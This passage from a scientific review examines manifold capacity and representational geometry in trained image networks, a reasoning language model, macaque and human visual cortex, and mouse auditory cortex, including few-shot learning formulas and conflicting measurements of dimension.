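van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, extended the approach to strong feature learning, in which the hidden layers change substantially. They found that the learned representation depends crucially on the units' nonlinearity. Nonlinear networks develop either redundant codes, which many units share, or sparse ones, which rely on few. In linear networks the hidden layers also come to represent the task strongly, yet the average prediction is the same as in the lazy regime. A large change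 in the representation therefore does not by itself guarantee better predictions.

### Feature learning and transfer to new categories

Chung's group carried out the main later studies of artificial networks described here, and Sompolinsky is not an author of any of them. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, her group trained two image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The group controlled how much the hidden layers changed by rescaling the networks' output. Test accuracy rose even in lazy training, where the hidden layers change little, but capacity rose more when these layers changed more.

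The group also proved a link between capacity and test accuracy for a two-layer network with a fixed random readout, trained for just one step on a particular kind of random data. Both quantities increase with the size of that step, so accuracy increases with capacity.

When the researchers froze the CIFAR-10 networks and trained a new linear readout on the 100 different categories of CIFAR-100, accuracy first rose as feature learning got stronger, then dropped sharply. Performance on the original ten categories showed no such drop.

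*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* examines whether manifold geometry can predict a network's failure on new categories. Among networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, those with lower-dimensional manifolds did worse on new categories, as did those with lower "utility", a measure that falls when a network compresses its manifolds more than it needs to separate them. Lower dimension raises capacity for the original categories, so it can help with the trained task but hurt transfer to another.

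The group then examined 20 architectures from a public library, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 architectures, the same set was better by both dimension and utility. Across nine other image collections, that set transferred better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The set with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better in only 37% of comparisons, apparently over all 20 architectures; on the same 126 comparisons, the published results give about 32%.

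This is useful evidence, but the comparisons are not independent, since eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet. The rule was right in only five of 18 cases on the two largest vision transformers. For corrupted versions of familiar categories, ordinary test accuracy was a better predictor than the rule.

Li and colleagues describe a result for few-shot learning that suggests why high dimension might help with new categories. Suppose a readout averages m examples of each of two new objects and assigns every further image to the nearer average. If an object's responses vary in many directions, the error in its average is unlikely to line up with a new image's deviation from the centre. The variance of the resulting noise is proportional to 1/(mD), where D is the participation ratio. This is only a partial explanation, because D here describes the new objects, whereas Chung's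 group measured the dimension of the old ones and trained readouts on full training sets.

Capacity can also reveal progress that test accuracy misses. In grokking, a network fits its training data quickly but starts to succeed on new data much later, and abruptly. *Two Speeds of Learning* studies this in small tasks such as adding numbers modulo 113. The manifolds gradually became easier to separate well before test accuracy jumped, while the network's own readout remained biased towards the training examples.

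### Concepts in a language model

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to Ministral 3 8B, an open-weight language model that writes out its reasoning. They gave it 256 logical expressions, each with 31 true-or-false steps. It got 99% of the final answers right with written reasoning and 59% when it had to answer at once.

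For each step, they divided the model's internal states into two manifolds according to whether the correct result was true or false. They then calculated how many random dimensions are enough to separate the two. For 256 unrelated points, the number would be about 128. Sompolinsky's original measure uses random labels, but this one uses the real labels, so it measures how accessible one particular fact is.

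Capacity for a step's result peaked just before the model wrote it, then fell almost to the level of random data. It rose again, less strongly, when a later step depended on the result. During the fall, a trained linear classifier could still recover the result with over 90% accuracy. Chun and colleagues infer that the model retains old results but makes them easy to separate only when a later step depends on them. The second rise persisted when they prevented the model from repeating earlier results, so it was not merely preparation for doing so.

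The same pattern appeared when the model judged people's eligibility from short written descriptions, and in other language models, some of which were much less accurate. All the tasks had a fixed sequence of steps, so the same moment could be compared across examples. The pattern has not been tested in open-ended reasoning or in much larger models.

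## Recordings from visual cortex

Cohen and colleagues predicted in 2020 that sensory hierarchies in the brain would reshape object manifolds as trained image networks do, with capacity rising and radius and dimension falling from stage to stage. Testing this requires recording responses to the same images in at least two stages of the visual pathway. The images must show each object in many positions, sizes and poses, because a manifold's shape depends on that variation. Each image must also appear many times, because a neuron's response varies between presentations, and any noise left after averaging makes the manifolds look larger.

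A set of 3,200 images from DiCarlo's group meets these requirements fairly well. It shows 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories, with 50 images of each object. The object's size, position and rotation vary from image to image, and the background is unrelated to the object. A 2015 dataset contains macaque responses to these images from 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in IT, with each image shown about 50 times. Each site picks up the combined activity of several neighbouring neurons. The three macaque studies of V4 and IT described below all used these objects, so their results are not fully independent.

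### Category manifolds in V4 and IT

In 2024, Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, including Sompolinsky, Chung and DiCarlo, compared V4 and IT with ten ResNet-50 networks in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*. Three of the networks were trained with ImageNet's category labels, and the other seven were trained on its photographs without labels, for example by learning to respond similarly to two altered copies of the same photograph.

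Capacity rose from V4 to IT while manifold radius (R_M) and dimension (D_M) fell, as predicted. The networks showed the same trends from their early layers to their last. The networks trained without labels ended with larger, higher-dimensional manifolds and lower capacity than those trained with labels. IT was closer to the networks trained without labels on all three measures.

Kuoch and colleagues caution that this does not show that the brain learns the way those networks do. The resemblance has at least two other possible explanations. Leftover noise would make IT's manifolds look larger, whereas the networks' responses contain no noise. The networks trained with labels were also more accurate, scoring 76% to 79% on ImageNet against 64% to 75% for the others, so IT may resemble less accurate networks.

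The researchers also compared which categories had centres close together and which varied in similar directions. On both measures, V4 and IT again matched the networks trained without labels better. Noise is a less likely explanation for this result, because there is no obvious reason why it would rearrange categories in that way. But eight categories form only 28 pairs, a small sample for such a comparison.

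Eight is also a small number for a theory that assumes very many manifolds. Kuoch and colleagues report using eight manifolds to compare directions, but do not specify how many they used to calculate capacity. The theory can estimate R_M and D_M from a few manifolds, because it calculates them from each manifold's shape. But eight manifolds are too few to show whether the number of separable objects grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Even for single points, the change from separable to inseparable is gradual at this size. A hyperplane through the origin can produce 23% of the labellings of eight points in three dimensions, 50% in four and 77% in five. In image networks, the measured capacity levelled off only at about 50 objects.

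As in image networks, the absolute capacity depends on how many images each manifold contains, so the change from V4 to IT is more informative than either value alone.

### Learning a new object from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, asked how well a readout can learn to distinguish two unfamiliar objects, such as a coati and a numbat, from m examples of each. The paper is the source of the few-shot result that Li and colleagues describe, in which a readout assigns each new image to the nearer of two averages, called prototypes. A single neuron could do this, without any change to the neurons that supply its input, if its weights equalled the difference between the prototypes and its threshold lay halfway between them.

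For new images of object a, the predicted error rate is the area of a standard bell curve beyond the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(mD) + O_b/m + O_a].

R_a² and R_b² are the mean squared distances of the responses to objects a and b from their respective centres. S is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a², and D is the participation ratio of object a's manifold. O_a and O_b measure how much each manifold varies along the line between the centres. The formula includes only the largest terms.

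The second term in the numerator is a bias against the more variable object. Its prototype tends to lie further from its true centre, so its images are more often nearer the other prototype. In one network, after one example of each flower, the readout identified 87% of prairie gentian images correctly but only 44% of plumbago images, which is worse than guessing.

The denominator contains three noise terms. The term 1/(mD) comes from chance alignment between errors in the prototypes and a new image's deviation from its centre. The term O_b/m comes from errors in object b's prototype along the line between the centres. The term O_a comes from the new image's variation along that line. More examples do not reduce O_a, so the error rate never reaches zero. This is true even when a hyperplane could separate the two manifolds, because the prototype rule uses only their centres.

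Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 categories absent from its training. The readout distinguished pairs of categories with 92.0% accuracy after one example of each and 98.6% after five. An untrained network reached only 56% after five. The formula predicted the errors closely, although it approximates every manifold as an ellipsoid.

Learning from a few examples also worked with the macaque recordings. With five examples, a readout from IT distinguished pairs of objects with 84% accuracy, compared with 69% for V4 and just over 50% for the pixels and a simulated V1, the first visual area of the cortex. On the same images, AlexNet reached 80% and ResNet-50 reached 93%. The macaque results are simulations based on recorded responses, so they show what a downstream neuron could learn from IT, but not whether animals or people learn this way. Sorscher and colleagues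 propose to test that by looking for the predicted asymmetries in people's errors.

### Why more dimensions can help

In this formula a higher dimension reduces error, but in the capacity formula it reduces the number of separable objects. Few-shot error depends on typical points. In a ball of radius R in D dimensions, a random point typically lies only about R/√D from the centre along any given direction, so extra dimensions help. Capacity depends instead on the worst-placed points, and some point always lies the full distance R away.

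For example, suppose two manifolds are equally large, S is 0.5 and the overlaps are negligible. With one example of each object, the formula gives an error of 19% at D = 12 and 7% at D = 35. With five examples of each, the error at D = 12 falls to 2.6%. Extra examples and extra dimensions reduce the same noise term, so dimension matters less as the number of examples grows.

It does not follow that a brain learning from few examples should raise its dimension as far as possible. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, studied a similar readout that learns many tasks based on the same underlying variables, such as the position and size of a chair. After p training images, its average error is

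E = (1/π) arctan √[π/(2pc²D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1].

D is the participation ratio of all the responses, and c measures how strongly the responses correlate with the variables. The factor f is high when the neurons represent different variables along separate directions with equal variance, and s is high when variation unrelated to the variables lies outside those directions.

Raising D reduces the error here too if everything else stays fixed. But the four quantities constrain one another, and Wakhloo and colleagues showed that the best code has a lower dimension early in learning than late. When examples are scarce, the best code represents the few most important variables strongly and the others weakly.

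### Conflicting measurements of dimension

Sorscher and colleagues measured the dimension of object manifolds by participation ratio and found that it rises from V4 to IT. Wakhloo and colleagues also found this increase. Kuoch and colleagues, however, found that D_M falls from V4 to IT.

One possible explanation is that the IT recordings have nearly twice as many sites. Sorscher and colleagues derived a correction for this: with M randomly chosen neurons, the measured dimension D(M) satisfies

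1/D(M) = 1/D + 1/M.

They estimate that D in IT would be about 12 with unlimited neurons. If D were the same in V4, measuring it with 88 sites would give 10.6 and with 168 sites 11.2, so the number of sites accounts for a difference of only about 6%. But the correction assumes random sampling. Wakhloo and colleagues warn that neighbouring neurons with similar preferences can lower the measured dimension, and this effect could differ between the two areas.

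The conflict also does not seem to come from one study grouping images by object and another by category. Wakhloo and colleagues analysed each category separately, pooling its objects, and still found a higher participation ratio in IT.

A better explanation is that the two measures are defined differently. The participation ratio ignores a manifold's overall size, but D_M increases with it, as it did for Chung and colleagues' 200-dimensional ellipsoid. R_M is smaller in IT than in V4, so the shrinking of manifolds from V4 to IT could lower D_M even as the participation ratio rises. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed their result with nonlinear estimates of dimension, but these also generally ignore size. A direct test would calculate both measures for the same manifolds, which none of these studies did.

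### Different routes in brains and networks

A second conflict is harder to explain by different definitions of dimension, because Sorscher and colleagues used the participation ratio for both brains and networks. In trained networks, dimension rose sharply in the early layers and fell in the late ones. It peaked in the layer that best predicts V4 responses, yet V4 had the lowest dimension of the visual areas they examined. V4 reached similar few-shot accuracy because the centres of its manifolds were further apart relative to the manifolds' size.

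Sorscher and colleagues gave the networks the same images the monkeys had seen and reduced the networks' responses to as many dimensions as there were recording sites, so different images or unequal numbers of units do not explain the mismatch. Their estimates of 12 dimensions for IT and 35 for ResNet-50's last hidden layer are less comparable, because the ResNet-50 estimate comes from ImageNet photographs. V1 was simulated with standard image filters, so recordings support the rise from V4 to IT but not the fall from V1 to V4.

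In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) also examined recorded V1 responses, using brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 natural scenes. The few-shot formula accurately predicted how well a readout could distinguish categories from the scans. To reduce noise and cover more categories, they based most of their geometric measurements on a model trained to predict each person's brain activity.

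Few-shot accuracy improved mainly in the early visual areas, as manifold centres moved apart. Across all the areas, the SNR correlated at 0.48 with the distance between centres and at −0.25 with dimension. In the first half of the networks' layers, these correlations were 0.08 and 0.40. The human and macaque results therefore both indicate that visual cortex does not go through the early expansion seen in networks.

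They disagree about the later stages, because St-Yves and colleagues found no rise in dimension after the early fall. Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, which probably hides some dimensions. The species and areas studied also differ, so the human data do not rule out a rise in macaque IT.

Noise is unlikely to explain the low dimension of V4, since random variation between trials usually raises the measured dimension. But it might explain why the brain avoids an expansion. St-Yves and colleagues suggest that high-dimensional codes can amplify such variation, a problem the networks do not have. They also suggest that the brain may use more local learning rules than the networks do, but they tested neither idea.

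A more general objection is that the participation ratio gives little weight to low-variance directions. St-Yves and colleagues acknowledge growing evidence that these directions reliably carry information about images and vastly outnumber the dimensions they measured. The participation ratio can still predict few-shot error, because it appears in the formula for the prototype rule. But a dimension of 12 is not a count of everything IT represents, and a different readout could use the low-variance directions.

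### Correlations between centres

Cohen and colleagues found that the centres of different manifolds became less correlated from layer to layer of a trained AlexNet. Kuoch and colleagues found that these correlations increased, both in their networks and from V4 to IT. According to the theory, higher centre correlations lower capacity, so the manifolds must have shrunk enough to more than offset this effect.

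The choice of categories may explain the rise in centre correlations. Sorscher and colleagues found that the readout confused objects with related meanings more easily, both in IT and in networks. If related categories move closer together at later stages, the average correlation among a few categories can rise, but the effect would be smaller in a sample of 50 ImageNet categories, where most pairs are unrelated. Pooling may also contribute in the networks, where the last measurement came after an average-pooling layer. Cohen and colleagues had found that a similar operation, max pooling, usually raises centre correlations. Pooling cannot explain the rise between V4 and IT unless the cortex does something equivalent.

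### Adding dimensions in V2

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, found that an earlier area, V2, separates stimuli by adding dimensions. Two macaques judged whether an illusory contour, created by moving dots, tilted left or right. The dots' motion had three features with two values each, so the eight stimuli can be represented as the corners of a cube. Changing any one feature reversed the tilt, so neighbouring corners always belonged to different classes and no plane could separate the two classes.

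The responses of 93 V2 neurons contained three directions for the features and four for feature combinations, including one for the contour's tilt. The feature directions appeared about 51 milliseconds after the stimulus and the tilt direction at 87. A plane can produce only 104 of the 256 possible two-way labellings of a cube's corners, but a linear boundary in the seven-dimensional space could produce all 256.

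This result is compatible with the theory of object manifolds, because Ma and colleagues measured the dimension of the whole set of stimuli, whereas R_M and D_M describe the variation within one object's responses. Capacity is higher when each manifold has few dimensions, but the centres of different manifolds must span many dimensions for a readout to separate them in arbitrary ways. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane with an adjustable threshold can realise every labelling of eight points in general position in seven dimensions. Eight points can span at most seven dimensions, so an experiment with more stimuli might find a greater expansion.

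### Tests beyond object recognition

Wakhloo and colleagues also tested their formula on recordings from V4 and IT, using tasks such as distinguishing chairs on the left of the screen from chairs on the right, and it accurately predicted the readout's errors. The clearest change from V4 to IT was a sharp rise in s, which means that unrelated variation overlapped less with the directions that represent an object's position, size and angle. This fits DiCarlo and Cox's argument that untangling can preserve such information for other tasks, although better recordings in IT than in V4 could also raise s.

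In *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied GLUE to more than seven datasets from different species, tasks and recording methods. They found that manifolds become easier to separate along the cortical hierarchy, during learning and as neural activity unfolds.

In *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy*, Suarez Omedas and Williamson (2026) used the theory to study how background noise affects three groups of neurons in mouse auditory cortex. They treated the responses to each of eight tone frequencies as a manifold and analysed 40 neurons at a time. In two of the groups, noise lowered capacity and raised R_M and D_M. It also made separately trained classifiers worse at detecting and identifying tones from these neurons' activity. In the third group,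 deep-layer neurons that project to other parts of the forebrain, neither the manifolds' geometry nor the classifiers' accuracy changed significantly.
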